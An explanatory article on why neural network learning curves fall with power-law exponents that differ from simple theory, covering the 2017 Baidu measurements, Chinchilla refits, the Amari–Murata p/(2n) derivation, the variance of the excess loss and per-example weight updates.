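# Why neural network learning curves fall faster or slower than simple theory predicts

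## What a learning curve shows and how steep the measured ones are

A learning curve plots a trained model's error against the number of examples in its training set. Engineers use learning curves to judge whether more data would be worth the cost, and theorists use them to test theories of learning. Most curves measured for neural networks have a different slope from the one the simplest statistical theory predicts.

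A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Its training set consists of n examples, each pairing an input (such as a photograph) with the output the network should produce (the name of the object in it). A loss function scores each prediction, with higher scores for worse ones. Common choices are the squared difference between the prediction and the correct value, and the cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of the probability the network assigned to the correct answer. To lower the average loss over the training set, an algorithm repeatedly computes the gradient, which lists how fast the loss changes as each weight changes, and moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss. Because a network can fit patterns that occur only by chance in its training set, researchers judge it by its test loss, the average loss on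 new examples from the same source.

The test loss depends on which examples are in the training set, so Viering and Loog (2021), in *The Shape of Learning Curves*, define the learning curve as the test loss at each training-set size n, averaged over many training sets of that size. Many neural-network researchers also use "learning curve" for a plot of a single network's loss against the number of training steps. Viering and Loog call that a training curve, and Novikov (2026), in *Learning curves in natural and artificial systems*, also treats the two separately.

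### The exponent and what it is worth

Even unlimited data would leave some loss. The opening of a sentence does not settle what the next word will be, some photographs carry wrong labels, and a network of limited size may be unable to represent the right answer. What remains is the irreducible loss, L∞. The excess loss is the test loss minus the irreducible loss, the part that more data can remove. Over wide ranges of n it often falls roughly as a power law:

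L(n) = L∞ + A·n^−β

The constant A sets the height of the curve and the exponent β sets its steepness. Taking logarithms gives log(L − L∞) = log A − β·log n, so the excess loss forms a straight line of slope −β on a log-log plot (one where both axes are logarithmic). If a curve is not a power law, its local slope on this plot changes with n.

Doubling the data multiplies the excess loss by 2^−β, and halving the excess takes 2^(1/β) times as much data.

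| Exponent β | Cut in excess loss when the data double | Data needed to halve the excess loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 2 times as much |
| 0.5 | 29% | 4 times as much |
| 0.35 | 22% | about 7 times as much |
| 0.07 | 5% | about 20,000 times as much |

The measured slope depends on whether a study first subtracts the irreducible loss, L∞. Without the subtraction, the total test loss L has the local slope −β(L − L∞)/L, which is shallower than −β and flattens further as L approaches L∞. A small exponent in such a study can therefore mean either slow learning or a large irreducible loss.

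### Bias and variance

Suppose again that many networks train on different sets of n examples. For any one test input, their predictions scatter around an average. The variance is the mean squared distance of the predictions from that average, and the bias is the distance between the average and the best possible prediction. With squared-error loss, the parts add up exactly:

expected test loss = noise + bias² + variance

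Noise here means the scatter in the correct answers. *Learning Curves for Analysis of Deep Networks* (Hoiem, Gupta and colleagues, 2020) gives the usual simple account, in which noise and bias stay constant as n grows and the variance equals σ²/n for some constant σ². The irreducible loss then includes the bias, the excess loss is all variance, and β equals 1.

But bias can also shrink with n, which may change the exponent. Hoiem and colleagues mention kernel density estimation, which turns data points into a smooth curve. If the analyst adjusts the smoothing to n, bias becomes the dominant term and the exponent changes. Bias similarly shrinks with n in a network that needs many examples of a rare pattern before it can use the pattern at all.

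The test loss also varies from one training set to the next, and the variance has its own exponent. Simple theory predicts that each doubling of the data halves the excess loss and cuts its variance to a quarter.

### The 2017 measurements

The slope became a puzzle in 2017, when researchers at the Chinese technology company Baidu measured it across several fields. For *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically*, Hestness, Narang and colleagues (2017) used roughly 50 years of processor time to train networks for translation, language modelling, image classification and speech recognition. They shuffled each dataset and took subsets from it, each about twice as large as the last, with sizes spanning two to three orders of magnitude. At each data size they searched for the network size that gave the lowest loss, and they scored all the networks for a task on the same held-out data.

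| Task | Training data | Measure of error | Exponent β |
|---|---|---|---|
| German–English translation | up to 4.5 million sentence pairs | wrong tokens (words or word pieces) | 0.128 |
| Predicting the next word | 0.1% to 40% of a billion-word corpus | cross-entropy | 0.066–0.070 |
| Predicting the next character | 0.01% to 4% of the same corpus | cross-entropy | 0.094 |
| Image classification | 1 to 800 images for each of 1,000 classes | wrong first guess | 0.309 |
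| Image classification | same | cross-entropy | 0.350 |
| Speech recognition | up to 11,940 hours of audio | wrong characters | 0.296–0.299 |

Hestness and colleagues summarised these results as exponents between 0.07 and 0.35. They took predicted exponents of 0.5 or 1 from earlier theoretical work, and compared their translation results with 0.5. One other measured exponent was close to 0.5: the rate at which the correct label was missing from an image network's five best guesses fell with an exponent of 0.488. The same networks and images gave 0.309 for the first guess alone, so the exponent depends on the measure of error as well as on the learner.

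Changing the network design or training algorithm shifted the curves up or down but barely changed their slope. Two different kinds of word-prediction network had nearly the same exponent, and switching the training algorithm lowered the character-prediction curve by about 5% but changed the exponent only from 0.094 to 0.095. The curves followed a straight line only over a limited range of dataset sizes. With fewer than about 25 images per class, the image networks did no better than random guessing. With much more data, small networks ran out of capacity. The curve for a speech network with 1.7 million weights levelled off at around 170 hours of audio, and the curve for one with 6 million levelled off at around 860 hours.

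In the translation experiments, the exponent depended heavily on what Hestness and colleagues held fixed. They first kept network size constant, as the theory does, and allowed for a floor in the fit. Networks with 17 million and 48 million weights gave exponents of 0.36 and 0.30. The exponent dropped to 0.128 only when they picked the best network size for each amount of data and fitted no floor. Since the theory concerns a fixed model, 0.30 and 0.36 are the fairer figures to compare with 0.5, and they fall short of it by much less than 0.128 does.

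Viering and Loog object that the 2017 study tried no other curve shapes and reported no analysis of how well the power law fits, and they regard the power law as only a good candidate. The largest networks also drifted above the trend at the right-hand end of the plots. Hestness and colleagues attributed this to poor tuning, and better tuning did close much of the gap, but an irreducible loss would bend the curve in the same way.

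### What newer measurements have added

Later studies of language models fitted the floor explicitly and found steeper curves. In the best known, the Chinchilla study of 2022, Hoffmann and colleagues trained more than 400 models and fitted the loss as a floor plus one term for model size and one for the number of training tokens. They obtained a data exponent of 0.285 and a floor of 1.69. In *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues reconstructed 240 of the data points from a published figure, refitted the same formula, and obtained an exponent of 0.366 and a floor of 1.82.

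These refitted values also show how much a floor can flatten a learning curve. For a model so large that its size no longer limits it, they imply a local slope in total loss of about −0.14 at one billion tokens and −0.04 at one hundred billion, although β is 0.366 throughout. A floor may explain some of the very low exponents reported in 2017.

In *Skaling*, Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026) differentiated the loss with respect to the amount of data, which removes the constant floor. On a grid of 404 language-model runs, the derivative fell with a log-log slope of about −1.3. Differentiating a power law makes its log-log slope steeper by one, so this corresponds to a β near 0.3. They also found that model size and data interact, so a single data exponent does not describe the whole grid.

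Other exponents are lower or higher. In *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026) predicted exponents of 0.185 for a corpus of simple stories and 0.141 for Wikipedia articles, and their measured curves agree with both. For image classifiers, Viering and Loog cite exponents of 0.3 and 0.7 from Hoiem and colleagues, whose fitting method slightly favours values near 0.5. In *Neural Scaling Laws for Deep Regression*, Čadež and Kim (2025) report exponents of roughly 1 to 2 for networks that estimate physical quantities from simulated images of magnets. Some curves therefore fall more slowly than simple theory predicts and others fall faster, and *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) still treats what determines the exponent as an open question.

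### Why "theory" can mean 0.5 or 1

How fast an estimate improves with more data depends on how its error is measured. If you flip a fair coin n times, you can use the share of heads to estimate the probability of heads. Hestness and colleagues prove that the average absolute error of this estimate falls as n^−1/2. It is about 0.040 after 100 flips and 0.028 after 200. The average squared error is 1/(4n), so it falls as 1/n, from 0.0025 after 100 flips to 0.00125 after 200.

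Most bounds on classification error have the exponent 0.5 for the same reason. For any fixed classifier, the error rate on n examples differs from the true error rate by an amount of order n^−1/2, just as the share of heads does. Training, however, selects a classifier because it did well on the training set, so its score may be partly luck. A guarantee must therefore cover every classifier that training could have selected. Hoiem and colleagues note that the standard measures of how rich this set of classifiers is, the VC dimension and the Rademacher complexity, both lead to bounds of the form c·n^−1/2, where c depends on the complexity of the model.

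Such a bound is an upper limit for the worst possible source of data. Viering and Loog point out that the worst source may differ at each n, whereas a learning curve describes one fixed source, and that the curve can fall much faster than the bound, even exponentially. A curve can also fall more slowly than the bound, as long as the bound is high enough to stay above it. This is usually the case for realistic networks, whose bounds Hestness and colleagues describe as loose or even vacuous. An exponent of 0.5 in a bound is therefore a weak reason to expect 0.5 in an experiment.

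The exponent 1 describes a different quantity, the average excess loss of a smooth model with a fixed number of weights. After training on n examples, the weights typically miss their best values by a distance of order n^−1/2. Because the loss is flat at its minimum, a small miss raises it in proportion to the square of that distance, which is of order 1/n. Viering and Loog quote an exact version from Amari and Murata, who showed in 1993 that the expected cross-entropy of a model trained by maximum likelihood behaves as H₀ + d/(2n), where H₀ is the lowest achievable loss and d is the number of weights. In *Explaining Neural Scaling Laws*, Bahri, Dyer and colleagues (2021) call this behaviour variance-limited and derive it by assuming little more than a well-behaved limit of infinite data.

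The 2017 cross-entropy results are therefore most naturally compared with an exponent of 1, not 0.5, which widens the gap between theory and measurement. Simple theory predicts that each doubling of the text halves the excess loss, but the word-prediction networks improved by less than 5% per doubling.

The 1/n prediction rests on several assumptions, and the slope can change when any of them fails. Novikov argues that different mechanisms can produce curves of the same shape, so the slope alone is not enough to identify which assumption failed. The prediction assumes that the best weights are fixed, although the weights that minimise the loss on n examples shift as n grows. It also treats the loss near the best weights as a quadratic function whose curvature is known exactly. It requires many more examples than weights, which large networks often do not have, and near the point where a network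 can only just fit every training example, the variance may grow with the data. Finally, it assumes that the network has already learned every pattern in the data, so that further examples only sharpen its estimates. If many weak or rare patterns are still missing, the excess loss falls only as fast as new examples make those patterns learnable.

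## Why simple theory says the excess loss halves when the data double

The prediction that excess loss falls as 1/n comes from a calculation that statisticians had long used for small models. In the early 1990s Shun-ichi Amari and Noboru Murata, then at the University of Tokyo, applied it to neural networks that output probabilities. They obtained the law that Viering and Loog quote. For a network with p weights that can represent the true source of the data exactly, the mean test loss is about

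L∞ + p/(2n)

*Statistical Theory of Learning Curves Under Entropic Loss Criterion* (Amari and Murata, 1993) calls this law universal because the network's design affects it only through the number of weights.

As with the coin flips, the mean squared error of an estimated average halves when the number of measurements doubles. *CS229T/STAT231* (Liang, 2016), course notes on learning theory, shows that when p averages are each taken over n measurements with independent errors of variance σ², their mean squared errors add up to pσ²/n. The weights of a trained network behave in much the same way, except that the data affect them only through the gradient of the loss, and an error of a given size raises the loss more in some directions than in others.

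### How far the fitted weights miss the best ones

Let w be the network's weights, L(w) the test loss and Lₙ(w) the average loss on the n training examples. Training on unlimited data would give the best weights, w*∞, which minimise L. Training on the n examples gives the fitted weights, w*ₙ, which minimise Lₙ. The excess loss is L(w*ₙ) − L(w*∞).

At w*∞ the gradient of the test loss is zero, which means that the gradients of individual examples average to zero over the whole source of data. The training loss averages over only n randomly sampled examples, so its gradient at the same point, g, is usually not zero. The gradient covariance, C, measures how much the gradients at w*∞ vary from one example to another. If the examples are independent, the covariance of g is C/n, so g typically has a size of order n^−1/2.

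Training moves the weights away from w*∞ until this remainder is gone. How far they must move depends on the curvature of the loss, which the Hessian, H, measures. A displacement δ changes the gradient by about Hδ, and training stops where the gradient is zero. Therefore g + Hδ ≈ 0, which gives

δ = w*ₙ − w*∞ ≈ −H⁻¹g

Strictly, this step involves the curvature of the training loss. The derivation replaces it with the curvature of the test loss, which is close to it when there are enough examples.

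In a model with a single weight, H is just a number h, and the displacement is −g/h, so the same sampling error moves the fitted weight less when the loss curves more steeply around the best weight. With many weights, the covariance of the displacement is H⁻¹CH⁻¹/n, called the sandwich covariance because C sits between two copies of H⁻¹. Lecture slides from Carnegie Mellon University, *Empirical Risk Minimization, Asymptotics, Optimism* (2022), describe the fitted weights as the true minimiser plus noise. This noise is approximately normal by the central limit theorem, since g is an average of many independent terms.

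### What the miss costs

The second half of the derivation turns the displacement into a loss. Near its minimum, the test loss is approximately

L(w*∞ + δ) ≈ L(w*∞) + ½ δᵀHδ

This quadratic approximation has no term proportional to δ because the gradient of L is zero at w*∞. Liang calls this the key to the 1/n rate, since it makes the excess loss depend on the square of the displacement.

Averaging over training sets replaces the products of displacements with their covariance:

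mean excess loss ≈ ½ tr(H · H⁻¹CH⁻¹/n) = tr(H⁻¹C)/(2n)

Here tr is the trace, the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. For a single weight with curvature h and gradient variance c, the formula reduces to c/(2hn). Curvature has two opposing effects. If h is four times as large, the fitted weight lands a quarter as far from its best value, so the squared distance is one sixteenth as large. But each unit of squared distance adds four times as much loss, so the excess loss falls to a quarter. Higher curvature therefore reduces the excess loss on balance, and the excess loss is largest in directions where the loss is flat and the gradients are noisy.

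The matrices H and C do not depend on n, so they set the height of the learning curve but do not change its exponent β, which is 1. In this theory, a better network design can therefore lower the curve but not make it steeper.

Murata, Yoshizawa and Amari, in *Learning Curves, Model Selection and Complexity of Neural Networks*, derived the formula for a broad family of losses, including cross-entropy and squared error, without assuming that the network can represent the truth. Thomas, Pedregosa and colleagues (2020), in *On the interplay between noise and curvature and its effect on optimization*, say the trace in the formula comes from a 1976 criterion by the statistician Takeuchi, which machine-learning researchers later rediscovered.

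### Why each weight adds 1/(2n)

When the network can represent the true source of the data and the loss is cross-entropy, H and C are the same matrix. The reason is that probabilities must add up to 1. Write q(y) for the probability that the network assigns to output y, so that the loss is −log q(y). Differentiating this loss twice with respect to the weights gives two terms:

∇²(−log q) = (∇q)(∇q)ᵀ/q² − (∇²q)/q

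The first term is the gradient of the loss multiplied by itself, and its average over the data is C. The average of the second term is found by multiplying its value for each output by that output's true probability, then adding the results. At the best weights the true probability equals q, so it cancels the q in the denominator and leaves the sum of ∇²q over all outputs. This sum is the second derivative of the total probability, which is 1 for every choice of weights, so it is zero. Only the first term remains, so H = C.

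The product H⁻¹C is then the identity matrix, which has p ones on its diagonal, so the mean excess loss becomes p/(2n). Each weight adds 1/(2n) to this loss, however sharply the loss curves in its direction, because directions with noisier gradients also have sharper curvature, which exactly cancels the effect of the noise.

The coin is the smallest example. A model with one weight estimates the probability of heads from n flips, so its mean excess cross-entropy should be 1/(2n), or 0.005 after 100 flips and 0.0025 after 200. A direct calculation agrees. For a fair coin, the excess cross-entropy is about twice the squared error of the estimated probability, whose mean, as before, is 1/(4n). (Both calculations ignore the extremely rare case in which all the flips land the same way and the model rules out the other side altogether.)

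In linear regression with noise of variance σ², the mean excess squared error is pσ²/n, as in the measurement example. Dividing the squared error by 2σ² converts it to the cross-entropy of a model with normally distributed noise, up to a constant, so the mean excess loss becomes p/(2n).

Liang points out that in the limit of large n, p/(2n) is the excess loss itself, with no hidden constants, and not just a bound on it. He also notes that the formula does not depend on the inputs. More varied inputs make the weight estimates more accurate but also make prediction harder, and the two effects cancel.

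If the network cannot represent the truth, C and H differ, and tr(H⁻¹C) replaces p. Murata and colleagues treat this number, which can be larger or smaller than the number of weights, as the effective complexity of the network. Ostrovskii and Bach (2018), in *Finite-sample Analysis of M-estimators using Self-concordance*, give the example of a model that estimates an average while wrongly assuming that the data have variance 1. If the true variance is 4, the model's single weight adds as much excess loss as four weights would in a correct model. If it is 0.25, the weight adds a quarter as much as usual. A wrong model can raise or lower the excess loss, and it raises the floor, L∞, but the exponent remains 1.

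The "universal" result applies to networks that output probabilities. In *Four Types of Learning Curves*, Amari et al. (1992) used an approximation from statistical physics to find different shapes for other learners. The error of a machine that gives a single definite answer falls as 1/n if the training answers contain no noise and only one setting of the weights is correct. If the answers are noiseless but a region of settings is correct, the error falls as 1/n². With noisy training answers, it falls only as n^−1/2. The constant can also differ. For noiseless machines that answer yes or no, *A universal theorem on learning curves* (1993) gives an excess of p/n, twice the value for networks that output probabilities.

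### Why the training loss is too low by the same amount

The training loss has its own minimum, at w*ₙ, and nearly the same curvature. Moving from there back to w*∞ therefore raises the training loss by about ½ δᵀHδ, the same amount by which moving from w*∞ to w*ₙ raises the test loss. The best weights do not depend on which examples happen to be in the training set, so the average training loss at w*∞ is L∞. The loss that the network reaches in training is lower:

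mean training loss ≈ L∞ − tr(H⁻¹C)/(2n)

As the data grow, the test loss falls towards L∞ and the training loss rises towards it at the same rate. The gap between them is tr(H⁻¹C)/n, or p/n when the network can represent the truth. Akaike used the p/n form in 1974 to choose between models. *Network Information Criterion* (Murata, Yoshizawa and Amari, 1994) extended his method to general losses and to networks that cannot represent the truth, so that an engineer could estimate from the training data alone whether extra units would improve a network.

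In theory, the midpoint between the two losses estimates L∞ without any curve fitting, but the training loss is noisy. Even at the fixed weights w*∞, it is an average of n random losses, so it varies between training sets by order n^−1/2, whereas the excess test loss varies by order 1/n. Murata and colleagues showed that most of this noise cancels in a comparison of two networks trained on the same examples if one contains the other as a special case, but not if their designs are unrelated.

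### How much the excess varies between training sets

The same derivation gives the whole distribution of the excess loss, including its variance. Suppose again that the network can represent the truth, so that C = H and the covariance of the displacement is H⁻¹/n. Measure the displacement along suitable axes, and scale each axis by the square roots of n and of the curvature. The result is p independent random numbers, z₁ to z_p, each normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1. In terms of these numbers,

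excess loss ≈ (z₁² + z₂² + … + z_p²)/(2n)

A sum of p such squares follows the chi-squared distribution with p degrees of freedom, which has mean p and variance 2p. So 2n times the excess loss follows this distribution, a result that Ostrovskii and Bach identify as Wilks' theorem. Dividing a random quantity by 2n divides its variance by 4n²:

mean = p/(2n)

variance = 2p/(4n²) = p/(2n²)

standard deviation = √(p/2)/n

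The variance in Liang's notes is twice as large because Liang halves the chi-squared variable but divides its variance by two instead of four. The general formula from Murata and colleagues, tr(H⁻¹CH⁻¹C)/(2n²), confirms the smaller value, because the trace is p when C = H.

Doubling the data therefore halves both the mean and the standard deviation of the excess loss and cuts the variance to a quarter. The decay exponent is 1 for the mean and 2 for the variance, so the variance falls faster.

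The exponent doubles because variance is measured in squared units. The mean and the standard deviation both fall as 1/n, so their ratio, √(2/p), is the same at every data size. On a log-log plot, the excess losses of networks trained on different samples should so form a straight band of constant width. With a hundred weights, the standard deviation is about 14% of the mean. With a million weights it would be 0.14%, and two training sets of the same size would give almost identical results. The results of real networks also vary with their random starting weights and the order of the training examples, which the formula leaves out.

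### An example with 108 weights

Müller, Finke and colleagues, in *Large Scale Simulations for Learning Curves*, tested the law on small networks and found that it held at large n. One of their networks has eight inputs, eight hidden units (units between the inputs and outputs) and four outputs. Each hidden unit and each output has eight incoming weights and one constant. This makes 9 × 8 + 9 × 4 = 108 adjustable numbers, so the predicted mean excess loss is 54/n.

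| Training examples | Mean excess loss | Standard deviation | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.0054 | 0.00073 | 5.4 × 10⁻⁷ |
| 20,000 | 0.0027 | 0.00037 | 1.4 × 10⁻⁷ |
| 40,000 | 0.0014 | 0.00018 | 0.3 × 10⁻⁷ |

The chi-squared distribution implies that about 95% of training sets with 10,000 examples should give an excess loss between 0.0041 and 0.0069. With 20,000 examples, the range is 0.0020 to 0.0035. The ranges do not overlap, so one network at each size would usually be enough to show that the loss had fallen. Measuring the exponent accurately would take more networks, because a 14% error in each point could noticeably change the slope of a line through two points.

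The figures assume that the test loss is known exactly. Müller and colleagues used 100,000 test examples. If the losses on single examples had a standard deviation of 0.5, their average would be uncertain by about 0.0016, twice the spread between networks trained on 10,000 examples. Networks scored on the same test examples share most of this error, so it shifts the whole curve up or down and has less effect on the differences between points. The shift still matters to anyone who needs L∞ to calculate the excess.

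### What the derivation assumes

Amari, Murata and colleagues (1997), in *Asymptotic Statistical Theory of Overtraining and Cross-Validation*, list three formal conditions: a network of the same design generated the data, the curvature matrix has full rank, and the examples are independent. The first condition is necessary for the simple values p/(2n) and p/(2n²) but not for the exponent of 1, which depends on the other two conditions and on several others that the derivation uses.

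1. The training examples are independent and come from the same source as the test data. Otherwise the covariance of the average gradient is not C/n. If every example appeared twice, for instance, n examples would carry the information of n/2, and the excess loss would be twice as large. The exponent would still be 1, because the loss of information is the same at every size. If the share of near-duplicates rose as the dataset grew, the curve would flatten.

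2. The test loss has one isolated minimum near the place where training ends. Networks always have many equivalent minima, since swapping two hidden units along with their weights changes nothing in the output. Eight hidden units can stand in 40,320 different orders. These copies do no harm as long as each is isolated, because the derivation holds around any one of them. It fails if larger training sets lead the network to a different kind of minimum, with a different loss and curvature.

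3. The displacement is small enough for the quadratic approximation to hold. The derivation drops all terms in δ³ and higher powers. In linear regression with squared error these terms are exactly zero, but in a neural network they are negligible only when w*ₙ is already close to w*∞.

4. The Hessian has full rank, which means that the loss curves upwards in every direction. Along a flat direction H⁻¹ does not exist, and nothing limits how far the weights can drift. Some flat directions are harmless. If a network turns four scores into four probabilities in the usual way, adding the same amount to all four scores has no effect, and the excess loss depends only on the directions that do have an effect. Amari, Murata and colleagues, in *Statistical Theory of Overtraining*, avoided this redundancy by adding a reference class with a fixed score, so that all 108 weights count. Other networks have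 a more serious problem. If a network has more hidden units than the task requires, many different settings of the weights can give the same best output, and these settings need not form a simple flat surface. For such singular models, *Equations of States in Statistical Learning* (2009) notes that Takeuchi's criterion, which contains H⁻¹, is not even well defined. Thomas and colleagues report that most eigenvalues of the Hessian (its curvatures along separate directions) are close to zero in deep networks.

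5. There are many more examples than weights. The derivation replaces the curvature of the training loss with that of the test loss, and a small sample gives a poor estimate of a matrix with p² entries. In linear regression each example adds curvature in only one direction, so with fewer examples than weights the training loss has no unique minimum at all. Ostrovskii and Bach prove that, for linear models with certain smooth losses, a sample size of order p · tr(H⁻¹C) is enough. This is p² when the model is right, or about 12,000 for 108 weights, before an unknown constant factor. Under stronger conditions on the data they reduce the requirement to nearly p. Neither result covers neural networks, but in simulations by Amari and colleagues the theory fitted well above about 30 examples per weight.

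6. Training reaches the minimum of the training loss. Gradient descent does so only if it starts in the right basin of attraction, the region from which every downhill path leads to that minimum. Many training algorithms also estimate the gradient from a few examples at a time. If their step size stays constant, the weights never settle but keep jittering around w*ₙ. Murata and colleagues show that this adds an amount to the test loss that is proportional to the step size and does not shrink with n, so on a learning curve it looks like a higher irreducible loss. Stopping training early matters much less when data are plentiful. Even with the best possible stopping time, Amari and colleagues calculate, the mean excess loss falls only by as much as it would if the network had half a weight fewer.

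## How the best weights move as examples are added

The 1/n law can be derived by comparing the weights fitted to n examples with the weights that unlimited data would give. It can also be derived by adding one example at a time and tracking how the fitted weights move. Each new example changes the training loss at fixed weights, because the loss now averages over one more example, and it also moves the best weights, which minimize that loss. Several recent studies measured only the change in the training loss at fixed weights. That change shrinks at the same rate for every network, so it gives almost no information about the slope of a learning curve.

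### One more example at fixed weights

Let Lₖ(w) be the mean loss of a network with weights w on the first k training examples, and let ℓₖ₊₁(w) be its loss on the next one. The total loss on all k + 1 examples is k·Lₖ(w) + ℓₖ₊₁(w). Dividing by k + 1 and subtracting Lₖ(w) gives

Lₖ₊₁(w) − Lₖ(w) = (ℓₖ₊₁(w) − Lₖ(w))/(k + 1)

This identity is exact for any weights and any loss function, because it describes how every running average changes. If 99 numbers have an average of 2 and the next number is 3, the average rises by (3 − 2)/100, or 0.01.

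Suppose the weights do not depend on the examples, and let s be the standard deviation of the loss from one example to another. When a new example is added to k others, its loss typically differs from their mean loss by about s, so the mean changes by about s/k. The change is zero on average, and its mean square is s²/(k(k + 1)), or roughly s²/k². With s = 0.5, the typical change is 0.0005 after 1,000 examples and 0.00005 after 10,000.

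This calculation doesn't involve the Hessian, so the curvature of the loss has no effect on either rate. It doesn't involve the test loss either, which stays the same at fixed weights however many training examples are added. A network whose weights never change therefore has a flat learning curve, although its training loss still settles at the rate 1/k.

### The step to the new minimum

Training on k examples gives the weights w*ₖ, where the gradient of Lₖ is zero. Gradients average in the same way as losses, so the gradient of Lₖ₊₁ at this point is g/(k + 1), where g is now the gradient of the new example's loss alone. Refitting, which means training again with the new example included, moves the weights until this remainder is gone. As in the derivation of the 1/n law, the distance depends on the curvature:

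w*ₖ₊₁ − w*ₖ ≈ −H⁻¹g/(k + 1)

The formula is exact for a model that estimates an average. If the loss on a measurement x is ½(x − w)², the curvature is 1 and g is w*ₖ − x. The estimate therefore moves by (x − w*ₖ)/(k + 1), which is the usual update of a running average.

*Large Scale Online Learning* (Bottou and Le Cun, 2003) derives the step for general smooth losses, with an error of order 1/k². The steps shrink as 1/k and point in nearly uncorrelated directions, so their squared lengths add. The sum of 1/k² from k = n onwards is about 1/n, and the mean squared distance remaining between w*ₙ and w*∞ is tr(H⁻¹CH⁻¹)/n, in agreement with the sandwich covariance. If the steps all pointed in the same direction, they would carry the weights infinitely far, because the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … has no limit.

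To test this, Bottou and Le Cun refitted a model with 20 weights at each of many data sizes. They drew the training sets from a million artificial examples and averaged the results over a hundred random orderings. As the training sets grew, the mean squared distance from the best weights approached the predicted line. They also trained the model in a single pass, taking one step of roughly −H⁻¹g/k for each new example. This gave almost the same test error as refitting. Even the smallest training sets on their plots had about 50 examples per weight, well inside the range where simple theory works.

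Their longer paper, *On-line Learning for Very Large Datasets* (2005), contains the full proof. It concludes that when data are practically unlimited, the main limit on learning speed is that the algorithm has not yet processed some informative examples. Extracting more from those already processed would help much less.

Statisticians have studied the effect of single examples since the 1970s, and machine-learning researchers call the resulting formula an influence function. They mostly use it to estimate how a trained network would change if one example were removed rather than added. *Influence Diagnostics in High-dimensional M-estimation* (2026) gives a version for models whose predictions depend on a weighted sum of the inputs. It uses the slope of the new example's loss after refitting rather than before. This matters when there are few examples per weight, because refitting can then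 noticeably change the prediction for the new example.

Large networks rarely meet the conditions for the formula. The derivation in *Under the Influence* (2026) assumes that training has reached a true minimum of the loss. If the loss has flat directions, H⁻¹ does not exist, so *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution* (2025) uses damping, which adds a small constant to the curvatures to make the matrix invertible. The formula also does not account for the path that training takes. According to *Capturing the Temporal Dependence of Training Data Influence* (2024), it treats the weights and the Hessian as constant throughout training, which is often untrue in practice.

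### How the steps add up to the 1/n law

At the fitted weights w*ₖ, the new example differs from the old ones because training has not adapted the weights to it. Its average loss is therefore the test loss, while the average loss on the old examples is the training loss. By the identity, adding the new example raises the training loss at the old weights by an average of

(test loss − training loss)/(k + 1)

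If the network can represent the truth, simple theory gives a gap of p/k between the two losses, where p is the number of weights. The average rise is then about p/k².

Refitting removes half of this increase in training loss. The step to the new minimum lowers the loss by ½gᵀH⁻¹g/(k + 1)². The average of gᵀH⁻¹g is tr(H⁻¹C), which equals p, so refitting removes about p/(2k²). The minimum training loss therefore rises by about p/(2k²) for each new example.

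The test loss falls by the same amount. On average, g points along the gradient of the test loss, so the step −H⁻¹g/(k + 1) lowers the test loss by about p/k². But g also has a random part that depends on the particular example. This part scatters the weights, which raises the test loss by about p/(2k²), so the net fall is about p/(2k²).

The network with 108 weights from the previous section shows how small these changes are:

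| Average effect of one more example | Formula | 108 weights, k = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Rise in training loss at the old weights | p/k² | 1.08 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Fall in training loss from refitting | p/(2k²) | 0.54 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Net rise in training loss | p/(2k²) | 0.54 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Net fall in test loss | p/(2k²) | 0.54 × 10⁻⁶ |

Summing p/(2k²) from k = n onwards gives about p/(2n), which is the excess loss in the 1/n law. Each example lowers the test loss by only about half a millionth, but the next 10,000 examples together lower it by 0.0027, which halves the excess loss.

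These average changes are hard to see in the training loss. If single-example losses have a standard deviation of 0.5, one more example typically changes the training loss by 0.00005, up or down, which is almost 50 times the average rise at the old weights. A study that records the absolute size of the change therefore mostly measures how much the loss varies between examples.

If the excess loss after n examples is A·n^−β, each new example lowers the test loss by about βA·n^−(1+β). With β = 1, the gain per example falls as n^−2. With β = 0.35, the image-classification exponent from 2017, it falls more slowly, as n^−1.35.

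### Networks that fit every example exactly

Large networks can often reduce their training loss to zero. In that case Lₖ(w*ₖ) = 0, and the new example raises the training loss at the old weights by ℓₖ₊₁(w*ₖ)/(k + 1). The average rise is the test loss divided by k + 1. If the test loss falls as k^−β, the average rise falls as k^−(1+β), which is faster than 1/k. With β = 0.35, doubling the data cuts the average rise to 39% of its former size, compared with 50% if it fell as 1/k.

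Refitting then brings the training loss back to zero. Because this minimum stays the same while the test loss keeps falling, it doesn't show how much the network still has to learn.

An irreducible loss slows the rate of decline towards 1/k, because the test loss then approaches a constant above zero. Slow learning alone cannot make the rate slower than 1/k, since even if more data did not improve the network at all, β would be 0 and the change would still fall as 1/k. The change would fall more slowly only if the typical difference between the new example's loss and the mean loss on the old ones grew with k. This could happen if the later examples were harder than the earlier ones, or over a range of data sizes where more data increase the test loss, as they can near the interpolation threshold.

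### Studies of how the loss surface settles

Since 2024, Nikita Kiselev, Andrey Grabovoy and colleagues, originally at the Moscow Institute of Physics and Technology, have studied how the training loss changes as a dataset grows. They treat the loss as a surface over all possible weights and ask how quickly it settles. In the first of these papers, *Unraveling the Hessian* (Kiselev and Grabovoy, 2024), they assume that Lₖ and Lₖ₊₁ have a minimum at the same weights, w*. For fully connected networks, they then derive a bound of the form

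|Lₖ₊₁(w) − Lₖ(w)| ≤ 2(M + B·R²)/(k + 1)

Here M is the largest loss on any single example at w*, R bounds the distance between w and w*, and B bounds the size of the Hessian, which the paper replaces with its Gauss–Newton part. B depends on the network's width and depth. The 1/k rate comes entirely from the identity, so the analysis of the Hessian affects only the constant multiplying 1/k.

Assuming that Lₖ and Lₖ₊₁ share a minimum w* implies that the best weights don't move when the new example is added. Both gradients are zero at w*, so the new example's gradient g is zero there too, and so is the step −H⁻¹g/(k + 1). If the assumption held for every k above some size, the best weights would stay fixed and the learning curve would be flat beyond that size. Kiselev and Grabovoy list the assumption among the limitations of their work.

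Their experiments also kept the weights fixed. They trained each network once on the whole dataset, then calculated its mean loss on more and more of the same images. One set of tests used 10,000 handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset, with networks of 1 to 10 layers and 4 to 64 units per layer. Others used images of clothing and everyday objects. The change in loss shrank as they added images, as the identity requires. Each network had already trained on every image, so the gap between training and test loss did not affect the results.

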